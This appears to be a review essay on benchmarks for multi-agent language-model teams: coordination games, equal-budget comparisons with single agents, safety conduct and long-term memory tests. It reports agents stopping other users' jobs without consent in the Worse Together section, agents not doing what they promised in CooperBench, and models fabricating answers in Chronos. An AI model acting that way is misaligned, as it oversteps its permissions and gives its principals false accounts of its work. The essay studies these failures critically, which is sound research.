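Companies may well combine models from different developers, so Tessera and colleagues also tried six mixed teams on Hard. They compared each team's score with the average its three models got when each played with copies of itself. All six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but five scored higher on base tasks. Changing the roles also changed the coordination score of a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models. It scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with the roles rotated so that Gemini was the miner, compared with an average of 11.9% when each model played with copies of itself.

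Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may struggle to align their messages or plans. They may be right, but a mixed team would lose some performance even if its models understood each other perfectly. Suppose a joint action needs all three agents, and one model does its part with probability 0.9 while the other two do theirs with probability 0.6. Three copies of the first model succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and three copies of either of the others with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, for an average of 0.387 across the three models. The mixed team succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324. Whenever an action needs everyone, a mixed team of unequal models will fall short of that average. To show that models misunderstand each other, a researcher has to find a larger loss than this or find the misunderstandings in the messages.

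### Competing for resources

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science problem about competition for resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both of the forks next to it to eat. At each step, it can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. If all five grab the left fork at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, a situation called deadlock.

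Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran the game both with all agents acting at once and with agents taking turns, 20 or 30 times per condition. In the basic version, the agents cannot send messages.

| Agent | Deadlocks, acting at once | Deadlocks, taking turns | Meals per step, acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 0.437 |
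| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.146 |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.303 |

Agents that chose at random had the lowest deadlock rate when everyone acted at once. Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same move, which causes deadlock, and choosing at random makes this less likely without any coordination. But the random agents shared the forks poorly, eating fewer meals per step than three of the models. A test of competition therefore needs to measure how much the team gets done as well as how often it deadlocks.

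Taking turns removes most of the difficulty, since each agent sees what the previous one did. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60.0% of these games, mostly by waiting too long. The benchmark also counts a game as a deadlock if the agents have not finished their meals within 30 steps, so a reported deadlock can mean that the agents blocked one another or that they did too little.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each move left deadlocks at 86.7%. Three rounds reduced them to 0.0%, and five rounds to 5.0%. Without messages, a prompt that told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left also eliminated deadlocks. Doubling the group to ten agents reduced deadlocks to 10.0%, but random agents also improved, from 13.3% to 0.0%, because a larger table is less likely to deadlock.

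They conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. The claim about the protocol is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model on which they varied the messages and the prompt. Ruling out capability goes too far, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had clearly different deadlock rates under the same protocol. These experiments also show that the number of message rounds is part of the task's difficulty, so anyone reporting a score should state it. If the prompt contains a rule for sharing, the test measures whether agents can follow the rule, not whether they can come up with one.

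### From games to websites and code

Agents are not deployed to share forks or chop trees, and a model might do badly in ALEM because it loses track of positions on a map, which has little to do with office work. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that results from a single environment may not transfer. Two benchmarks with more practical tasks offer some evidence on whether they do.

*AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) simulates a web on which each site answers questions only through its own agent. A user's agent has to decide which of 100 website agents to contact, question them, and combine their replies. The sites hold 18.4 million documents in total. The tasks are searching the web, making recommendations based on browsing history, answering short factual questions, and writing longer research reports. The benchmark mainly tests how well agents work with information that is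 split between them. The website agents do not compete with one another and never have to act together.

For comparison, Zhong and colleagues let the same models search one central index of all the documents. Dividing the documents among website agents reduced retrieval accuracy less for stronger models. In web search with Gemini 3 Flash, the top five results contained 63.8% of the correct documents with the central index and 58.5% with website agents. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the figures were 54.8% and 29.9%.

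On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 67.9% with website agents and 60.4% without them, a difference of four questions out of 53. It also scored 67.9% when it chose the websites itself and queried them with an ordinary search tool, so it did not need to talk to other agents to get this improvement. Without the search-tool condition, readers could easily have attributed the improvement to coordination.

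Zhong and colleagues also tried to determine which side caused each failure. In web search, they attribute a failure to the user's agent if it never contacted a site that held a correct document, and to the website agents otherwise. By this rule, the user's agent caused 60% of Qwen3-4B's failures but only 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The rule is easy to apply, but it slightly overstates the website agents' share because it includes cases where they return the right document and the user's agent ignores it.

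#### A test with two programmers

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests coordination in software development. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two new features to a real open-source project. Two agents each receive the description of one feature and implement it in a separate copy of the project. They can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all of them pass.

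People with software experience wrote the features to be compatible but often touch the same code. In 77.3% of the tasks, even the reference solutions conflict when a program merges them without adjustment. Khatua and colleagues wrote a joint solution for every group of features, which proves that each task is possible. For comparison, one agent implements both features.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents | Relative loss |
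|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

Across all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents, or 41% fewer after adjusting for task difficulty. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 30%, which does not match these counts.) MiniMax-M2 codes better than either Qwen model but lost the largest share of its successes when paired. As in ALEM, individual skill was a poor predictor of coordination.

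In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. If features succeed independently and two succeed together 68.6% of the time, three would do so 57% of the time and four 47%. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that working in a larger group itself reduces success.

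Messages helped much more in ALEM than in CooperBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 70% of its coordination score in ALEM when it could not send any. In CooperBench, GPT-5 succeeded on about 28% of tasks with or without them, and none of the five models gained significantly from messages. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits for four of the five models. But agreeing on who edits which lines is not enough. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly and still failed because they never discussed which parameter values their code should use. A joint action in ALEM requires little more than the right place and time, which may explain the difference. Someone who looked only at ALEM would probably overestimate how much messages help agents that write code together.

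Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42% of them, an agent had said clearly what it was doing, and its partner carried on as if it had not. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents failed to share information or left questions unanswered. An agent that cannot see its partner's files cannot check a claim such as "I added the handler at line 50". Human developers can usually read each other's code before they merge it, so these results may overstate the coordination problems of agents that share a repository. Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams but did not test human pairs.

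Both ALEM and CooperBench separate coordination from individual skill, and both find models that are good at one and weak at the other. This is some support for using games, but it does not show that game results can predict which model will be the better programming partner, because the two benchmarks have no model in common. A researcher could test this by running the same ten or so models on both and comparing the rankings. Until someone does, a company choosing agents for software work should rely on a coding test, and use games like ALEM and DPBench to study factors, such as the number of message rounds, that are hard to isolate in a real project.

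## Comparing a team with one agent on an equal budget

In SILO-BENCH and CooperBench, single agents usually beat teams. When a team wins, it may be because it used more computation, so a useful baseline gives one agent the same task and the team's total budget. If five agents each write 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the single agent should get 5,000.

### What to hold equal

"The same budget" can mean at least four things.

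| Budget | What it counts | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Text the models write while working towards an answer | Ignores the cost of reading, which is higher for a team |
| Total tokens | Everything the models read and write | Treats a token from a cheap model like one from an expensive model |
| Money | Tokens at current prices, plus paid tools | Goes out of date when prices change |
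| Elapsed time | Time from start to finish | Favours teams whose members work in parallel |

If a task comes with a 20,000-token policy, one agent has to read 20,000 tokens and a team of five has to read 100,000 in total. A budget that counts only reasoning tokens doesn't include that difference.

The way the budget is measured can change which side scores higher. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with an ensemble, in which several copies of a model answer separately and a judge picks one answer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and a cap of 10,000 reasoning tokens, the ensemble scored 0.458 on one set of questions and the single agent 0.456, a gap that is probably smaller than the differences between equivalent setups. But the ensemble used 3,163 tokens on average and the single agent only 960. When the ensemble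 also used about 1,000 tokens, it scored 0.419, which is 3.7 percentage points below the single agent. Measuring the budget in elapsed time could favour the ensemble again, because if four workers shared the 3,163 tokens equally and ran in parallel, each would write about 790, fewer than the single agent's 960.

Averages per agent can also mislead, because the cost of running a team depends on its total use. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as the team grew.

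### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela used questions that require a chain of facts, such as where the architect of a particular city's tallest building was born. They took the questions from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, using only MuSiQue's four-step questions. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, the DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all without tools. Each team had to divide the single agent's cap on reasoning tokens among its members. The scores below are average accuracy over the four models and both benchmarks.

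| Design | How it works | 100 tokens | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Reasons, then answers | 0.290 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| One agent, longer thinking | The prompt also asks it to compare interpretations of the question | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.397 | 0.424 |
| Sequential team | A planner sets ordered steps, a worker does each one, and an aggregator answers | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.387 |
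| Parallel subtasks | Workers solve separate parts of the question | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.399 |
| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work separately | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.381 | 0.423 |
| Debate | Two agents answer and criticise each other | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.420 |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer and a judge picks | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.420 |

At 100 tokens, most teams beat the single agent. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent has the highest average. Three of the teams nearly match it at 10,000 tokens, but they use far more of the budget. On MuSiQue with Qwen3, for example, the single agent used 1,462 tokens and scored 0.271, while the ensemble used 6,230 and scored 0.245.

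Tran and Kiela treat the sequential team as the closest comparison to the single agent, because it also works through the question in order but must pass intermediate results as messages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions were answered correctly only by the single agent, and 72 only by the team. On 23 of those 124 questions (about 19%), the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. The 72 questions that only the team got right show that the two methods fail on partly different questions.

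An important exception to the single agent's lead is MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 5,000-token cap, where debate scored 0.470 and the ordinary single agent scored 0.419, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. The single agent prompted to think longer scored 0.455, which is statistically indistinguishable from debate. A researcher who tested only the ordinary prompt would have credited the whole gain to the team.

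#### Budget controls that do not control the budget

Tran and Kiela could only request a token budget for the Gemini models through Google's API, and Google's documentation describes the setting as a guide, not a hard limit. When they requested 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported usage averaged 1,687 tokens per MuSiQue question, but its displayed reasoning averaged only about 359. When they requested 1,000, the displayed reasoning averaged 354.

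Teams also displayed more reasoning than single agents at the same requested budget, because they call the model several times. At a requested 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro displayed about 693 tokens of reasoning as a sequential team and 390 as a single agent. Tran and Kiela therefore matched requested budgets, the only quantity they could set directly, and they warn that actual use may differ.

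This problem probably explains much of the teams' lead at 100 tokens. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.654 as a sequential team and 0.368 alone, but the API reported 281 reasoning tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. The two open-weight models stayed within the cap. Averaging only their scores cuts the sequential team's lead at 100 tokens from 7.4 percentage points to about 2. Tran and Kiela say 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement, which is another reason to discount this budget.

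### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the correct answer, let C be everything the single agent can read (including its own earlier reasoning), and let M be the messages that team members send each other.

1. The team produces its messages from the context, so M = g(C), where g may involve chance. Anyone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from M.
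2. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing cannot add information about Y. Therefore I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).
3. Let Pₑ(X) be the lowest error rate that any decision rule can achieve if it sees only X. Someone who has C can always generate M from it and then apply the best rule for M. Therefore Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).
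4. An ideal agent that reads the full context will thus make no more errors than an ideal agent that reads only the messages.

If a question has four equally likely answers and the context determines which is right, the context carries 2 bits of information about the answer. A message that rules out only two of the four carries 1 bit, and even a perfect reader of the message will be wrong half the time.

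The mathematics is correct, but it proves less about real agents than it may seem to. It includes no token budget, so it can't show whether a team or a single agent does better when budgets are equal. It also assumes ideal readers, which use all the information in their input. An agent's own reasoning is computed from the question, so by the same inequality it adds no information about the answer. Yet the single agent's accuracy rose from 0.290 to 0.426 as Tran and Kiela allowed it more reasoning. Reasoning helps because it completes some of the steps between the question and the answer, and a message from another agent can help in the same way.

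#### When one agent uses its context badly

Tran and Kiela acknowledge that real models use their context imperfectly, and they tested what happens when that use gets worse. They let Qwen3 write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning on MuSiQue questions, damaged that text, and had the model answer from the damaged version. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent scored 0.243 and the sequential team 0.217. With 70% replaced, the team scored higher, at 0.225 compared with 0.200 for the single agent.

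Other kinds of damage gave teams less of an advantage. When Tran and Kiela masked 70% of the words, the team came out slightly ahead, but the single agent kept its lead when they deleted 70% of the words or inserted 30 irrelevant sentences. These tests support the idea that a team can cope better when the model's own reasoning is corrupted. They do not establish that a team copes better with long documents, because Tran and Kiela did not damage the source material.

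#### When no agent has the full context

The argument also assumes that one agent can read everything. Suppose two agents each see a different coin and need to determine whether the coins landed the same way up. Neither agent alone has any information about the answer, but a single message between them is enough to determine it. This does not contradict the theorem, because neither agent had C. Hospitals that cannot share patient records, or customers who each have a private assistant, are in a similar position.

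Finally, the argument applies to predicting an answer, not to acting. One agent cannot carry out ALEM's simultaneous actions alone, however much it knows. The argument also does not show whether several agents can finish sooner.

### Where teams do better

The broadest evidence on when teams help comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. The designs were a single agent and four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents never communicate, and a final step just joins their outputs. Agents in centralised teams report to an orchestrator, those in decentralised teams discuss the task among themselves, and those in hybrid teams do both. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

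| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: finding facts on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing code | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
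| PlanCraft: planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

The financial tasks divide well because one agent can read regulatory filings while another reads the news and a third looks at a company's operations. PlanCraft tasks don't divide well. A single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

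The last column helps separate the effect of coordination from that of extra work. On the financial tasks, agents that never communicated achieved about 70% of the best team's gain, so most of the gain did not require communication. On web browsing, independent agents did much worse than one agent, while a team that communicated did slightly better. However, the independent agents' outputs were joined without choosing among them, which is a weak way to use separate attempts. A better baseline would add a judge that picks one answer.

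Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule fitted 94% of 16 model-benchmark pairs. But the regression term for it is no longer statistically significant when they allow for having only six benchmarks, and teams show a small gain on Workbench, where one agent solves 62.9% of the tasks. The 45% limit is therefore not established, but it is a reasonable guess about where to try a team first.

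It is unclear whether the teams and single agents had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues write that they matched total reasoning tokens, at a mean of 4,800 per trial, but they also report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), so they should have had nearly equal successes per 1,000 tokens if they used the same number of tokens. Instead, single agents had 67.7 and the teams had 21.5. The matching may cover reasoning and leave out messages, but the reported figures are not enough to confirm this. If the teams did use more tokens, their gain on financial tasks is less impressive and their loss on PlanCraft is worse.

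#### Anthropic's research system and larger teams

Anthropic's 2025 report on its multi-agent research system describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search in parallel. When asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%.

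Anthropic compared its multi-agent system with a single agent, but not on an equal token budget. It reports that an ordinary agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. It found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and concludes that teams work mainly because they help to "spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

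That conclusion partly favours teams. Tran and Kiela's single agents often stopped after 1,000 or 1,500 tokens when they could have used 10,000, so a bigger allowance does not guarantee more work. A team can be a practical way to use a large token budget. It can also save time: *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports a 90% reduction in research time on complex queries. Someone who needs an answer within the hour may reasonably prefer a team, even if one agent uses fewer tokens per correct answer. Researchers should therefore test both arrangements at several budgets and plot success against tokens actually used, rather than report one point.

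Companies now run much larger teams. Zhang cites Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, and a project in which sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together* that OpenAI used a large number of agents for its 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations. These examples are good evidence that teams can complete very large projects. To show that a project needed a team, someone would have to have a single agent attempt it on the same total budget, which could take months. Until someone runs that test, these projects best support the claim that teams are faster.

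### Comparing conduct as well as success

A team can complete a task and still behave worse than one agent would. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks in which safety conflicted with cost. In one, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents had to choose between the two goals, because the test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

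Srinivasan and colleagues compared one programmer with a team of a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model, and each combination of model and design had about 30 runs. In the first task, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. The second task asked for a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation, and its safety score was the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

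| Model | Team minus one agent, sepsis | Team minus one agent, news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A safety test of a single agent, or of a team on one task, would have predicted either result poorly. In both tasks, safety and business scores move in opposite directions almost by design, so a benchmark that scored only savings or views would have tended to rank the less safe system higher.

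To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 percentage points to 4. This fits the researchers' explanation that each agent kept to its own part and none took responsibility for the whole. The explanation has less support in the news task, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so the analysis does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

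Group chats and peer review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. A fair comparison has to match instructions as well as tokens. Because this remedy adds safety warnings to the prompts, Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. They did not describe matching tokens, but a shortage of tokens would not explain why agents that found a problem left it for someone else.

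#### Agents that serve different people

In *Worse Together*, each agent works for a different user, and the users compete for something they share. Paliskara and colleagues used 77 scenarios to compare these teams with a coordinator that serves every user. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share a budget of computing tokens that is too small for all their jobs. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% and 12%, and teams without messaging achieved 7% and 2%.

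The teams' conduct also differed by model. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times on average and Opus 5 never. Episodes with such interference usually had higher scores than other episodes of the same scenario, so an evaluation that counted only completed work would have rewarded it. (A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.)

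Some of the teams' failures came from the harness. In an environment where personal assistants arrange a group order or booking, one user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to half of cases the message had not yet reached its context. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 45.5% succeeded with no change and 73.1% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

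Instructions mattered just as much in a clinic where patients' agents compete for urgent appointments. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator scored 84.3% without those instructions, so the team's higher score does not show that a team is better at the job. A fair comparison would give the coordinator the same instructions.

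Paliskara and colleagues do not report matching tokens either, but the teams probably used more. One pass through 74 of the scenarios with Opus 5 took about 5.4 billion tokens across all arrangements, and the teams that exchanged messages used 3.4 billion of those. An equal budget would more likely widen the coordinator's lead than remove it.

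## Testing recall across sessions

Agents share facts through messages and use persistent memory to keep them from one session to the next. A recall test measures persistent memory by asking an agent about earlier sessions and scoring its answers. Most memory benchmarks are recall tests.

### Building a recall test

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, wrote 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, in five steps.

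1. A language model invents a user's recent life on a topic such as travel or pets and proposes questions about it. People then filter and rewrite them, and only about 5% of the generated questions survive.
2. People break each answer down into the facts it depends on, called evidence statements.
3. For each statement, a language model plays both sides of a chat in which the user mentions the fact in passing. People edited about 70% of these evidence sessions.
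4. A program shuffles the evidence sessions in among unrelated chats and dates them all.
5. The agent receives the sessions in order and then the question. A judge, GPT-4o, compares its reply with the answer key.

In one item from a copy of the data on Hugging Face, the user asks for advice on waterproof cameras and mentions getting back from a rafting trip that day. The later question is how many days ago the trip was. An agent that remembers only the camera request can't answer it.

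Step 4 lets researchers make the history as long as they like. The two standard versions are LongMemEval-S, with about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, and LongMemEval-M, with 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens.

#### One question, three sessions

Another question asks "How many different doctors did I visit?" The answer is three: a primary care physician, an ear, nose and throat specialist, and a dermatologist. Suppose that in March the user asks which humidifier to buy, because their primary care physician blamed dry air for a cough. In April, they want to know how to rinse their sinuses, as the specialist recommended. In May, they ask about sunscreen and mention that a dermatologist has just checked a mole. (These three sessions are invented, but the question and answer are real.)

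The agent has to store three remarks that were not the main subject of any session, find all of them later, and count each doctor once. A mistake on any of them makes the total wrong, and the judge's instructions give no credit for naming only two of the three doctors. In a cleaned copy of the data on Hugging Face, the input for this question is 111,685 tokens long with the full history and 506 with only the evidence.

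Hindsight, a memory system whose developers publish its individual answers, failed a similar question about how many items of clothing the user had to pick up from or return to a store. It retrieved 67 memories, found a blazer at the dry cleaner's and a pair of boots at Zara, and answered two, but the expected answer was three. The answer alone does not show whether storage, retrieval or counting failed.

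#### Types of question

| What the question requires | Number in LongMemEval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the user mentioned in one session | 70 | The name of a pet |
| Something the assistant said in one session | 56 | A restaurant it recommended |
| Applying a preference or personal detail | 30 | Advice on sneezing at home that takes the user's cat into account |
| Combining several sessions | 133 | How many doctors the user visited |
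| Reasoning about time | 133 | How many days ago the user went rafting |
| Using an updated fact | 78 | How often the user has worn a pair of sneakers |

The pet and restaurant examples are made up. In the sneaker question, which Hindsight answered correctly, the user had worn the shoes four times early on and six times by the end, so "four" is wrong even though the user once said it.

Thirty of the 500 questions rest on a false premise, and the agent should decline to answer them. In one, the user asks how long an iPad case took to arrive but had never mentioned buying one. Hindsight correctly replied that it had no record of the purchase, although it had stored the five-day delivery of a laptop backpack, which it could have confused with the case.

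### From LoCoMo to LongMemEval-V2

LoCoMo, which came out a few months before LongMemEval, uses long chats between two people. The version in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) has ten conversations and 1,540 questions about single facts, combinations of facts, times and general knowledge. That version leaves out questions that the agent should decline to answer, and LoCoMo has none about updated facts. The conversations are also short enough for a current model to easily read each one at once. *LightMem* (2025) puts their average length at about 9,000 tokens, and another count puts it at 16,000.

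Newer benchmarks make recall harder in different ways. BEAM, introduced in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), uses much longer conversations. Memora, introduced in *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026), uses facts that change often. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces chats with records of an agent's work.

| Benchmark | History | Questions |
|---|---|---|
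| LoCoMo (2024) | About 9,000 to 16,000 tokens | 1,540 in the version above |
| LongMemEval (2024) | 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens | 500 |
| BEAM (2025) | About 100,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 |
| Memora (2026) | On average 155, 615 or 1,991 sessions per user | 600 |
| LongMemEval-V2 (2026) | About 25 or 115 million tokens | 451 |

BEAM has ten types of question and scores each answer against a list of points it should contain, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. *Beyond a Million Tokens* found that standard models did worse as conversations grew longer.

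#### Penalising outdated facts

LongMemEval's judge accepts an answer about an updated fact even if it also repeats the old value, but Memora penalises this. In Memora, a program simulates ten users over a week, a month or a quarter and records every fact they add, change or withdraw. Each question has a list of valid facts that the answer must include and, where relevant, outdated ones that it must leave out.

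Uddin and colleagues combine the two in a measure called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy:

FAMA = max(0, P − λ(1 − A)), where λ = N_forget / (N_presence + N_forget).

P is the share of required facts that the answer includes, A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and the two N values count the criteria of each kind. Suppose a user who has grown bored of one director's films asks for a recommendation, and the answer should include three facts and leave out one. An answer that includes all three but also suggests a film by that director has P = 1, A = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.75. With three outdated facts instead of one, λ would be 1/2, and an answer that included all the required facts and all the outdated ones would score 0.5.

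Uddin and colleagues tested four language models, each given as much of the history as fit in its context window, and six memory systems. Both groups often reused outdated facts, and the researchers conclude that memory systems help only marginally. But all six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, while the models tested directly included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good memory system could therefore have performed poorly because of the model that wrote its answers.

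#### Questions about an agent's past work

The histories in LongMemEval-V2 record an agent using a shop, a forum and workplace software, including its failed attempts. The questions test what an experienced colleague would know: what a page contains, how it changes after an action, which steps complete a task, which problems keep recurring, and which assumptions from other websites are wrong for this one. Some answers appear only in failed attempts, so a system that stores only successful attempts will miss them.

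A memory system reads the records one by one, then returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence for each question. The same model writes the answer for every system, which avoids the problem in Memora's comparison. The strongest ordinary retrieval system averaged 48.5%. A coding agent that searched the records as files reached 69.3%, and a version with extra instructions and search tools reached 72.5%. These scores measure recall and don't show whether the agent would do the next task better.

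### What a score of 95% leaves out

Chronos, a system from PricewaterhouseCoopers, keeps the original conversations and a separate calendar of dated events, and lets an agent search both. In March, Sen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) reported in *Chronos* that the system, using Claude Opus 4.6, answered 478 of the 500 LongMemEval-S questions correctly (95.6%). In October, *MemStrata* (2026) reported 95% on LongMemEval and 90.91% on LoCoMo with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that runs locally. *MemStrata* used its own "source-aware" grading, so the two LongMemEval scores are not strictly comparable.

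Of Chronos's 22 errors, 15 were on questions that combine several sessions. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger Opus 4.6 reduced most kinds of error but not fabrication, which was common on questions the agent should have declined. Sen and colleagues found mistakes in the answer key and in the judge's marking, so some of the 22 answers may have been right. With so few errors left, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of better memory.

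A high score also reflects only what the questions test. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every correct answer in LongMemEval is a fact that appears literally in the conversation, so an assistant can score well without learning how a user tends to make decisions. Uddin and colleagues found that 85% of LongMemEval questions and 94% of LoCoMo questions need evidence from at most two sessions. They also found that a fact changes at most twice before any LongMemEval question, whereas a real customer may change address, plan and payment method several times over a few years.

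These tests also do not show whether an agent uses what it remembers. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) makes this objection to LoCoMo and similar benchmarks, and instead gives agents sequences of professional assignments where later assignments build on earlier ones.

### Finding the evidence and answering correctly

Many memory systems search their store for relevant passages and give the best matches to a model, which writes the answer. Researchers can score the search separately with Recall@k, which checks whether the first k results contain the evidence. A strict version requires all the evidence, while a lenient one requires only one piece. Suppose a user who has mentioned several doctors in different sessions asks how many they have seen. If the first five results include only the session that mentions the dermatologist, the search succeeds on the lenient measure, but the model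 will probably answer "one".

In April 2026, the developers of MemPalace, an open-source memory system, advertised a LongMemEval score of 96.6%. The project collected more than 47,000 GitHub stars in two weeks. The score was lenient Recall@5, which measures retrieval rather than whether the system answers questions correctly. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) puts the system's accuracy at about 67.2%. Comparing the advertised score with another system's accuracy would therefore overestimate MemPalace by almost 30 percentage points.

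The developers also claimed perfect scores on LongMemEval and LoCoMo. For LoCoMo, the system retrieved 50 results per question, which in effect returned the entire conversation. With ten results, its recall was 60.3%, or 88.9% when a language model reordered the results. For LongMemEval, the developers had corrected the last errors by inspecting specific wrong answers. They later replaced that claim with one of 98.4% recall on 450 questions they had not used for tuning.

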